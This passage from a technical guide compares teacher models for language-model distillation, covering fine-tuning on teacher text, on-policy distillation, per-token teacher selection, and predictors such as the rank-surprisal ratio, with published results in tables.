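The better teacher depended on the subject, which the average doesn't show. After training on mathematics questions, QwQ-32B's student scored almost seven points higher than DeepSeek-R1's in mathematics but four points lower in programming. A developer who needs a programming assistant could pick the wrong teacher by looking only at the average.

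The most recent evidence concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, had five teachers attempt a mix of programming and system-administration tasks and trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recorded attempts from each. These are the student's scores, in per cent, on one set of software repairs and two sets of command-line tasks:

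| Teacher | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five models on these three benchmarks but the worst teacher on all of them. It was also the only one without public weights. If its full reasoning was hidden, its recorded attempts contained less of the working behind each action, which would be a disadvantage however strong the model was. None of the other four was clearly the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues chose GLM 4.7 after rescaling the benchmarks to weight them equally, but the plain averages of the top three are within half a point of each other, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5 were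 clearly better teachers for software repairs.

### Small students and long reasoning

One explanation for these results is that small students can't follow sophisticated reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, using ten students, two pairs of teachers and problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The teachers in the first pair were the same size, but QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces full of second thoughts, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short, direct solutions. The second pair was a 72B and a 3B model from the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows how much better each student did with the first teacher named in the column heading than with the second, in percentage points averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

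| Student | Long reasoning over short | 72B teacher over 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 4.3 |

All five students with 3B parameters or fewer learned better from short reasoning traces, and all five larger ones learned better from long traces. Li and colleagues describe a small student trained on long traces that repeated its thoughts without stopping. They suspect that small models lack the necessary background knowledge, because a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long traces than the general 1.5B model.

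The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, and one problem in the smaller set moves the average by about 0.7 points, so differences such as −0.8 and 0.3 mean little. The 3B teacher gave better results only with the three students smaller than itself. The Qwen2.5-3B student was the same model as its small teacher, and most of the other students were larger than that teacher. Unsurprisingly, a 32B student learned more from a 72B model than from a 3B one.

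### The missing baseline

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment for the six Qwen students, using Li and colleagues' published data and code, and added each student's score before distillation. In most cases, the student had scored higher before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues think that fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions overwrote some of the mathematical ability the students had gained during their original training. If so, the table above mostly shows which teacher's solutions overwrote less of that ability.

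They also criticise Li and colleagues for training only on problems that both teachers in a pair had solved. This is a fair way to compare the quality of two teachers' explanations, but it removes the stronger teacher's main practical advantage of solving more problems, including harder ones.

For their own test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks. To ensure that the students had something to learn, they picked tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average when all the models saw a few worked examples in the prompt. The students had 0.5B to 7B parameters, and each learned from every training example that its teacher had solved. They compared teachers of 14B and 72B parameters and, separately, the short and long reasoners from Li and colleagues' experiment.

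Even among these 15 tasks, distillation consistently helped on only 11 in the comparison of teacher size and 10 in the comparison of reasoning length. Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked at those tasks for signs of a capacity gap, meaning that the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost this advantage as the students grew. They found such signs in 8 of the 11 tasks for teacher size, but in only 2 of the 10 for reasoning length. Where one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's at every size.

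They then repeated the training using only the examples that both teachers in a pair had solved. The table shows the students' average accuracy over all 15 tasks, in per cent.

| Teacher | All examples the teacher solved | Only examples both solved |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| 72B | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| 32B, short reasoning | 67.8 | 64.9 |
| 32B, long reasoning | 69.1 | 66.1 |

With this restriction, the 72B teacher fell from slightly ahead of the 14B teacher to slightly behind it. The effect was much larger on a task that involves filling in the missing brackets in a sequence, where the 72B teacher had solved far more examples. On that task, the two teachers' students differed by 18.5 points on average without the restriction and by 0.25 points with it. Having more correct examples therefore explains most of the 72B teacher's advantage there. It doesn't explain why long reasoning helped,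 since the long reasoner kept its lead of just over one point.

Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that a stronger teacher is clearly preferable once it supplies about 1.3 times as many correct examples as a weaker one. They call this threshold approximate, and it comes from only two tasks, but it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' results. Yang's 11 teachers correctly answered between 78% and 86% of the problems whose answers could be checked, so none could supply even 1.2 times as many correct solutions as another. Because the teachers differed so little in this respect, other qualities of their text could have determined which was best.

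The individual task results are uncertain because Kajitsuka and colleagues trained each student once and tested it on about 100 questions per task. With that many questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the count of 8 in 11 could easily have been a few higher or lower. But the two criticisms of the earlier experiment don't depend on these counts. A comparison of teachers needs to include the student's original score, and it should use everything each teacher got right.

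Li and colleagues' small students did worse with long reasoning, but Yang and colleagues' 3B student did worst with the three teachers that wrote the least. The amount of training may explain this conflict. Li and colleagues trained on their examples twice, whereas Yang and colleagues trained on theirs ten times and used a higher learning rate for the 3B student. A small model may need this heavier training to learn a long style of reasoning. The teachers that wrote less also differed between the studies. Li and colleagues used an ordinary chat model that wrote textbook-like solutions, while GPT-OSS and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which Yang and colleagues used, are reasoning models that write tersely. Yang and colleagues found GPT-OSS-20B's phrasing unusually hard for a student to predict.

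Long reasoning traces also increase the compute needed after training, because the student learns to write long responses. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a student trained on long traces wrote 3,385 tokens per response on average, compared with 576 for one trained on short solutions. If the two are about equally accurate, the second reaches that accuracy with much less compute.

### Mixing teachers

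A developer who can't decide might combine several teachers. Li and colleagues tried this with one part long reasoning to four parts short. Their Qwen2.5-3B student averaged 45.9% with the mixture, against 43.4% with short reasoning alone and 40.3% with long. However, Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that the mixture run had used a larger batch size (the number of examples the student sees before each adjustment of its parameters). That meant only a tenth as many adjustments, so the student stayed closer to the original model, an advantage in a setting where training did harm. In a similar test that mixed solutions from a large and a small teacher, the large teacher's solutions alone did at least as well as the mixture once both runs used the same batch size.

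Yang and colleagues also found no benefit from mixing teachers at random. When they picked a random teacher's solution for each of the 5,000 problems, the Qwen-2.5-7B student reached 45.7%, slightly below the average for students trained on each of the 11 teachers separately and more than six points below the best of them.

Pooling one solution from every teacher for every problem, 55,000 in all, raised the Llama student's score to 41.5%, compared with 28.2% with its best single teacher. The Qwen-3-14B student's score fell from 77.4% to 72.7%. The Llama student may have needed more data, as Yang and colleagues suggest, since it had seen little reasoning before. The experiment can't show whether 55,000 solutions from one good teacher would have helped it as much.

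### Comparing teachers at equal cost

If much of a strong teacher's advantage is the number of problems it solves, a smaller teacher can make up for some of it by attempting each problem more times. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) tested this with two Google models, Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B, on the MATH problems. The 9B model could write three solutions with the computation that the 27B model needed for one. At equal computation, the 9B model's solutions produced the better student in all three cases tested: a separate 7B model, the 9B model itself, and the 27B model. Both teachers are now old, but any two teachers can be compared at equal computation in the same way.

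Suppose a developer has $120 and 1,000 problems, half of them ordinary and half hard. The strong teacher costs 3 cents per solution and the cheap one 1 cent. The success rates below are invented, and attempts are independent.

| | Strong teacher | Cheap teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | 4 | 12 |
| Success rate on ordinary problems | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate on hard problems | 20% | 5% |
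| Correct solutions | 1,600 | 2,700 |
| Ordinary problems solved at least once | 487 | 499 |
| Hard problems solved at least once | 295 | 230 |

With one attempt at each problem, the strong teacher would have produced 400 correct solutions and the cheap one 225. At equal cost, the cheap teacher produces 1,100 more correct solutions and solves slightly more of the ordinary problems, but it still solves fewer of the hard ones. The strong teacher may be worth its price if the student has to learn the hard problems.

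The same calculation shows when three cheap attempts are as good as one expensive attempt. If the strong teacher solves a problem with probability s and the cheap one with probability c, the cheap teacher is at least as likely to solve it for the same money when

(1 − c)³ ≤ 1 − s

At s = 60%, the cheap teacher needs a success rate of about 26%, and at s = 20% it needs about 7%. In the example, it reaches 40% on ordinary problems but only 5% on hard ones, so it is the better choice only for ordinary problems.

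Teachers should be compared by price per solution, not per token. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking wrote about five times as many tokens per problem as GPT-OSS-120B. Even at a third of the price per token, it would cost about 1.7 times as much per solution. Training on more solutions also takes longer, so a full comparison includes the cost of training the student.

Extra solutions to the same problem are useful up to a point. Guha and colleagues kept the total number of solutions at 31,600 and found that 16 solutions to each of a smaller set of questions worked about as well as one solution to each of many. For agents, Raoof and colleagues found that increasing the data from 31,600 to 100,000 attempts by repeating the same tasks brought no clear improvement, while rewriting some of the task descriptions for variety did. A cheap teacher's extra attempts are therefore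 most useful when the developer has few problems and only a few solutions to each.

### Whether to discard wrong solutions

The usual procedure removes solutions with wrong answers, but the benefit is uncertain. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 solutions to mathematics questions and reduced them to 31,600 in several ways. The student averaged 41.6% when trained on a random selection and 40.0% when trained on solutions selected by having another language model check them. Training on all 63,200 gave 41.9%. Yang and colleagues also found no gain from removing wrong solutions when they picked the most suitable solution for each problem from all the teachers.

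A possible reason is that wrong answers are most common on hard problems, so filtering them out leaves the student with easier material. A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain many useful steps, and a correct answer can be a lucky guess after bad steps. Correct solutions are still the safer choice when they are plentiful and easy to check. When they are scarce, a developer should test the filter before discarding half the data.

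### A procedure for choosing a teacher by its text

1. Measure the student before doing anything else. Test it and the candidate teachers on the target tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. A lead of 30 points for the teachers is a good sign but no guarantee. If the student is already close to them, distillation may well make it worse.

2. Choose four to six candidates whose licences or terms allow training on their outputs. Include the strongest, a small reasoning model, and a teacher that has worked for similar students. Make sure that they differ in how much they write, and check that the text includes the reasoning the student is supposed to learn.

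3. Give every candidate the same few hundred problems. Record the cost per solution, the number of tokens and the share of correct answers, separately for ordinary and hard problems. Dividing the cost per solution by the share of correct answers gives the cost of one correct solution. In the example above, it is 7.5 cents for the strong teacher and about 4.4 cents for the cheap one.

4. Spend the same amount on each remaining candidate. Let the cheaper ones make more attempts at each problem, and keep every correct solution, including several to the same problem and those to problems that only one teacher solved.

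5. Train one student per teacher and test each after a short and a long period of training. Use the same batch size and learning rate for all, and note how many adjustments each student makes, because a student that trains less may look better only because it has changed less. Yang and colleagues needed about 56 GPU-hours to train a 7B student on 5,000 long solutions, so a pilot with 1,000 should take around 11.

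6. Compare the results with the score from step 1, sampling several answers to each question. If no student beats the original model, change the training or the tasks before looking for another teacher.

7. If two teachers are about equal, prefer the one whose student writes shorter responses. Then buy the rest of the data in stages, and when more attempts at the same problems stop helping, spend the money on new problems.

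## Choosing a teacher that scores the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from an AI company, compares training on a teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games reach positions that a novice will rarely face. With on-policy distillation the novice plays and the teacher grades every move. The training repeats four steps:

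1. The student receives a problem and writes a response, sampling one token at a time.
2. The teacher reads the response. At each position it computes the probability it would have given to the student's token, taking the student's own text up to that point as the context.
3. The software scores each token as ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The changed student then writes new responses.

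In the earlier example of the cat, the scores are 0.34 for "mat", −0.22 for "sofa" and −0.92 for "moon". The student writes "mat" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so its average score is −0.117. With the sign changed, this is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Raising the average score and lowering the reverse KL are the same thing.

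### What reverse KL rewards

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. Forward KL mainly penalises it for leaving out what the teacher would write. The difference matters when a small student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose a problem has two good next steps, factoring and substitution, and one bad one, guessing. The student can end up in one of two states:

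| | Factor | Substitute | Guess | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | | |
| Student A | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favours Student B, which guesses a third of the time, while reverse KL favours Student A, which has almost lost one of the two methods but guesses as rarely as the teacher. For a task with one checkable answer, Student A is clearly the better model, though its output is less varied. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL made the generated text less diverse and gave unstable signals where the teacher itself was uncertain.

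### Errors that compound

The usual argument for on-policy distillation is that a student trained on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, which matters most in long responses. Suppose such a student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each token, and that every token after a mistake is bad. A response of H tokens then contains about 0.0001 × H²/2 bad tokens on average, which is 0.5 for 100 tokens and 50 for 1,000. A student that recovered immediately would average only 0.1 bad tokens in the longer response. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, mistakes included, and the teacher gives higher scores to continuations that repair them.

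In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this effect when the student could copy its teacher. They made each teacher by training the student's own starting model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at problems more likely. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, the student matched its teacher after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When they instead used the far more capable DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to teach a 3B student school mathematics, fine-tuning left the student well short of its teacher.

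They conclude that on-policy distillation is useful mainly when the student is too limited to represent the teacher. A large teacher may rarely write the simple solution that a small student could manage, so the student rarely sees it in the teacher's text. If the student writes that solution itself, the teacher can still score it. Their proof that this can work treats a whole response as one step, so errors can't compound. It also assumes that the teacher's scores agree with correctness, except on responses the student couldn't produce anyway. The comparison with DeepSeek had no on-policy run, so it shows a weakness of fine-tuning but doesn't show that on-policy distillation overcomes it.

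### Teachers that reason as the student does

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student with no post-training. The first teacher was the standard Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. For the second, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, so this teacher, like the student, started from a base model. The two teachers had broadly similar scores, but the second consistently produced the better student.

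To measure how alike two models are, they compared the k tokens that each considers most likely at every position of the student's text, with k = 16:

overlap ratio = average over positions of (number of tokens on both lists) / k

If the lists share 12 tokens, the overlap at that position is 75%. At the start of training, the student overlapped more with the teacher made from the base model than with the standard Qwen3-4B. The overlap with the standard Qwen3-4B caught up later in training, but the accuracy of the student trained with it did not.

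The better teacher had learned from DAPO-Math-17K, the same problems on which the students then practised, which may explain part of this result. In another experiment with that teacher, practising on these problems produced a better student than practising on an equally large set of other mathematics problems, even though the overlap was lower on the DAPO problems. Higher overlap therefore does not always indicate a better match.

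A similar way of reasoning was also not enough. The next experiments used R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen models on text from its reasoning model R1, and JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning.

| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed over 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No improvement |
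| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Fell back to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Fell back to about the same level |

R1-Distill-7B was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL-1.5B, but it did not improve one student and made the other worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues argue that it had nothing new to teach because it was trained on the same data as R1-Distill-1.5B and differed only in size. Reinforcement learning made larger teachers more useful. Machine Heart's *Why Bigger Teachers Don't Teach Better*, a summary of the study, reports that in one comparison the student closed 5.3% of the gap to R1-Distill-7B, but 16.9% of the gap to a version trained further with reinforcement learning. For a Qwen3-1.7B student with a 4B teacher, the share rose from 15.6% to 58.6%.

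JustRL-1.5B is the same size as its student, so its success as a teacher matters mainly to someone who wants to combine the abilities of several specialised models into one model.

The overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens during training was a better guide to choosing a teacher than how often the teacher scored correct responses above wrong ones. The overlap rose from 72% to 91% with JustRL-1.5B, the better teacher, and stayed flat with R1-Distill-7B. The shared tokens carried 97–99% of both models' probability, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on all of the student's 16 most likely tokens. Comparing scores would have picked the wrong teacher. Given one correct and one wrong response from R1-Distill-1.5B, R1-Distill-7B gave the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B.

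Even with the good teacher, training became unstable when the limit on response length was 10,000 or 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 gave the best results. In a separate test, Li, Zuo and colleagues took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher continue. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. The compounding problem partly returns, because the teacher, rather than the student, now has to continue from unfamiliar text.

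### A different teacher for each token

Since the teacher only scores text, a developer can switch teachers in the middle of a response. In *Compatibility Matters*, Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-4B student two teachers and compared rules for choosing between them at each token. One rule picks the more confident teacher, meaning the one whose probabilities have lower entropy. Another picks the teacher whose probabilities, or internal representations of the text, are closer to the student's.

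They tested these rules on programs in Triton, a language for graphics chips. In the combined task, the student had to solve a competition mathematics problem and write a correct program in the same response. In the program-only task, it could reason at length before writing the program. Both tasks used Dr.Kernel-8B, a Triton specialist, as one teacher. The second teacher was a mathematics specialist for the combined task and a 30B reasoning model for the program-only task. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

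| Training | Combined task | Program-only task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Dr.Kernel-8B only | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| The other teacher only | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Teacher fixed for each section of the response | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| More confident teacher at each token | 2.4 | 22.4 |
| Closer teacher at each token | 4.4 | 14.3 |

Each teacher used alone made the student worse at the program-only task, but choosing between them for each token made it much better. On ordinary programming problems, the rules for choosing made little difference, and a code specialist used alone gave about the same accuracy.

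Wei and colleagues suggest choosing by closeness when the teachers are fine-tuned versions of the student, and by confidence when they come from elsewhere. This suggestion has some support from their mathematical model but fits the experiments poorly. They used Dr.Kernel-8B in both Triton tasks, but classed it as related to the student in one and unrelated in the other.

They also warn that a teacher can be confident and wrong. If one teacher gives a wrong step a probability of 0.98 and another gives the right step 0.80, the confidence rule selects the first teacher, and the student learns the mistake. Even a teacher that is confident and right can reduce variety. In some of their runs, the confidence rule raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Choosing a teacher close to the student doesn't prevent errors either, because that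 teacher may share the student's mistakes. A developer should check each teacher's confident answers against known solutions before using either rule.

*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the preference for close teachers. Its seven teachers were all copies of the student that could see some or all of a worked solution. At each token, the method took a majority vote among the teachers on whether to raise or lower the probability of the student's choice, then used the teacher in the majority whose probabilities were farthest from the student's. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on three sets of competition problems from 51.1% to 57.0%, while using the nearest teacher in the majority raised it to only 53.3%.

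The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. All seven teachers were the same model as the student and reasoned like it, so distance mostly reflected what the worked solution had added. The vote was also essential. Choosing the farthest teacher without it gave 52.9%, while choosing a random member of the majority gave 56.6%, nearly as good as choosing the majority's farthest member.

The claim in the title has weaker support. In a preliminary test, Luo and colleagues had a teacher take over for a short stretch of the student's response and measured how much this improved the final answer. The best teacher at one point in a response was also the best at another only about half the time. But they completed only four responses for each teacher at each point, so the best teacher would often change by chance alone. The best single teacher, used for every token, reached 56.2%, less than a percentage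 point below the full method.

### DOPD and the larger teacher

Showing a teacher extra information can backfire, because the student learns to imitate conclusions it has no means of reaching by itself. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, call this "privilege illusion". Their method gives the same hint, a breakdown of the problem into steps, to the teacher and to a copy of the student. If the two still disagree strongly about a token, the hint can't be the reason, so the difference probably reflects ability. The method then treats four kinds of token differently:

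| With the hint, the teacher and the student's copy | Model to imitate | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree, and the teacher gives the token more probability | Teacher | 1.0 |
| Disagree, and the copy gives it more probability | Student's copy | 0.6 |
| Agree that the token is likely | Teacher | 0.6 |
| Agree that the token is unlikely | Student's copy | 0.3 |

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, a Qwen3-1.7B student rose from an average of 39.1% to 51.4% on eight benchmarks, close to the teacher's 52.8%. Plain on-policy distillation reached 43.9%. The results for Qwen3-0.6B, which started at 26.2%, bear most directly on the choice of teacher:

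| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student, plain method | Student, DOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.8 | 29.7 | 40.3 |

With the plain method, the smallest teacher was best, so training on the student's own text does not remove the capacity gap. With DOPD, the order reversed and the largest teacher was best. A large teacher that does poorly in one trial of the plain method may therefore do well with a different method. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the hints for DOPD, so the DOPD students had help from a third model that the plain students lacked. Hints alone don't explain the gain, since adding them to the plain method eventually made the results worse, but we can't tell from this comparison how well DOPD would work with hints from a weaker source.

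### What changes in the choice of teacher

The most promising candidates have the student's tokenizer, a similar starting point and further training in the target subject. A larger model's size is a poor reason to expect success, but one from the same family is still worth trying. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the plain method closed 39% of the gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The Tsinghua study reported 15.6% for the same two models, but used different training problems and tests.

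Trials also take more compute than they do with fixed text. Each student generates different responses, which change as it trains, so the developer can't save a teacher's probabilities once and reuse them. A short run for each candidate, with responses limited to a few thousand tokens, should show whether the overlap and the student's accuracy are rising. If the overlap starts low, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text first may help. Li, Zuo and colleagues improved their results this way with 200,000 responses from the standard Qwen3-4B, though the comparison student had no equivalent extra training.

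The evidence comes almost entirely from Qwen models, with no student larger than 8B parameters. The Tsinghua experiments covered only mathematics, and it is still unknown whether their two conditions hold for programming or for agents.

Because many commercial APIs withhold token probabilities, the candidate teachers are in practice the developer's own models and models with published weights. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that scoring only the token the student wrote worked about as well as comparing several tokens at each position. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that methods that compare several tokens need the teacher's probabilities for the student's most likely tokens. Even an API that listed the teacher's most likely tokens would therefore often omit the ones on which the student was most wrong.

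## Ranking candidate teachers before training

The procedures so far all end in trial runs, which take a lot of compute. With text-only access, each candidate also has to write a full set of solutions before the student can train on them. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, one set came to about 45 million tokens on average. At 56 GPU-hours to train a 7B student and four to test it, one run for each of the 11 teachers would take about 660 GPU-hours. The same student can read and score 200 solutions from each teacher in less than half an hour in total, and the teachers have to write only about 1.8 million tokens each on average. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that predict, before any training, which teacher will produce the best student.

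### Why simple predictors fail

A teacher's size and test score are easy to look up, but they hardly predicted the results of Yang and colleagues' 55 pairings. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same with other models in *In Good GRACEs*. They trained a 1B Llama student with each of 15 teachers, and the rank correlation between the teachers' and students' GSM8K scores was 0.11. Llama 3.3 70B was the strongest teacher, but its student solved only 44.5% of the problems, compared with 52.2% for the best student.

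The student's average surprisal on a teacher's text looks more promising, because it depends on both models. It is the student's loss on the text before training, and computing it takes one forward pass over the text. Low surprisal should mean that the text is easy to learn.

Low surprisal can also mean that there is little to learn. For Yang and colleagues' Qwen-2.5-7B student, the texts with the lowest surprisal came from Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super, but four teachers with higher surprisal produced better students. The two GPT-OSS models, whose texts had very high surprisal, were also poor teachers. Ranking teachers only by low surprisal therefore misses the better ones in between.

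*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) found that surprisal averaged over whole reasoning traces predicted the wrong teacher, while scoring each step with only a little of the preceding text predicted the right one. However, Panigrahi and colleagues point out that the test involved only three teachers. With 11 teachers, Yang and colleagues found that a version of this step-by-step score raised the average correlation only from 0.49 to 0.51. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) picks the teacher with the lowest average loss on early tokens alone. This method does not need full traces, but it still relies on the assumption that lower loss indicates a better teacher.

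### The compatibility-adjusted reward

An earlier attempt combined surprisal with a measure of quality. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, trained five students of 1.5B to 4B parameters on responses from 20 teachers to 100,000 everyday instructions. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student. To predict such results, they proposed the compatibility-adjusted reward:

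CAR = r / (1 + β × L)

Here r is the average score that a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) gives to the teacher's responses, L is the student's average surprisal on them, and β sets how much surprisal counts. Xu and colleagues used β = 3. A teacher with a reward of 10 and a surprisal of 1.0 scores 10 / 4 = 2.5. A teacher with a reward of 8 and a surprisal of 0.6 scores 8 / 2.8 ≈ 2.86, so it ranks higher despite its lower reward.

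The score had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the students' results, but the same reward model without the surprisal term reached 0.87. Most of the improvement came from one student, Qwen2.5-3B. Quality was also unusually easy to predict here because, in the tests, a GPT-4 model judged which of two responses was better, which is close to what a reward model estimates. On Yang and colleagues' mathematics problems, a language model's rating of the solutions had a correlation of only 0.52.

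### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues kept surprisal but reversed its role. They argue that a good trace contains tokens that the student would probably not have written but would have considered. Such tokens have a high surprisal, yet they stand near the top when the student's candidates for the next token are listed in order of probability. A token's place on that list is its rank, so the student's most likely token has rank 1. For a single token, the measure is:

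token ratio = rank / surprisal

A low value means that the token is new to the student without being strange. Averaging this ratio over a trace doesn't work, because a token with a probability of 0.9999 has a surprisal of 0.0001 and a ratio of 10,000, which swamps everything else. Yang and colleagues therefore weighted each token's ratio by its surprisal. The surprisals in the numerator cancel:

sum of (surprisal × rank / surprisal) / sum of surprisals = sum of ranks / sum of surprisals

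Any rank above 100 counts as 100, because a bizarre token can have a rank in the tens of thousands. The result is the rank-surprisal ratio, and lower is better. The next table shows the calculation for two invented traces of four tokens each.

| Token | Trace A: probability | Rank | Surprisal | Trace B: probability | Rank | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 2 | 1.61 |
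| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 3 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Sum | | 5 | 1.58 | | 8 | 6.21 |

The ratio is 5 / 1.58, or about 3.2, for Trace A and 8 / 6.21, or about 1.3, for Trace B. A lower ratio is better, so Trace B ranks higher. Ranking by average surprisal would put Trace A first, even though the student could almost have written it unaided. If the last token of Trace B were a strange one with rank 60 and probability 0.001, the ranks would add up to 66 and the surprisals to 11.7, raising the ratio to about 5.6.

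Real traces fail in both ways. In one solution, GPT-OSS-20B wrote "Check no extra trick", and the student, Qwen-2.5-7B, ranked "trick" 1,414th among possible next tokens. Nemotron-Super's wording was so conventional that the same student often ranked the next token first, with hardly any surprisal.

For a whole teacher, the ratio divides the average rank by the average surprisal across its solutions. These are the values for Qwen-2.5-7B, with the score the student reached after training:

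| Teacher | Average surprisal | Average rank | Ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 0.75 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.26 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 0.80 | 2.42 | 3.02 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 1.84 | 3.09 | 48.3 |
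| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.13 | 3.92 | 3.47 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.24 | 4.56 | 3.69 | 40.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

Yang and colleagues give the score of DeepSeek-R1's student as 47.3 in one place and 47.8 in another. The table uses 47.8, which fits the correlation they report.

### How well the ratio predicts

The rank correlation in these studies is Spearman's. It compares two rankings of the same n teachers:

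correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a teacher's places in the two rankings. DeepSeek-R1 is fifth by ratio and sixth by its student's score, so it contributes 1 to the sum. For all 11 teachers the sum is about 18, which gives 1 − 108 / 1,320, or 0.92. The average over the five students was 0.86.

The second-best measure that Yang and colleagues tried was far behind, at 0.65. It is a simple formula that gives higher scores to long solutions and to frequent use of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

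However, three weak teachers with terse solutions, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and the two GPT-OSS models, make the task easier because almost any sensible score ranks them last. Without them, the published figures give an average correlation of about 0.73 for the ratio and about −0.2 for average surprisal. The ratio can therefore still tell good teachers apart, though less reliably, while average surprisal cannot.

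The ratio also depends less on the individual student than its derivation suggests. When Yang and colleagues computed it with Qwen-3-14B and used those values for all five students, the correlation was still 0.79, so much of what the ratio measures must be a quality of the text that suits many students. Changing the limit on ranks from 100 lowered the correlation, to 0.70 with a limit of 50 and to 0.82 with a limit of 500. The best limit may differ for other models.

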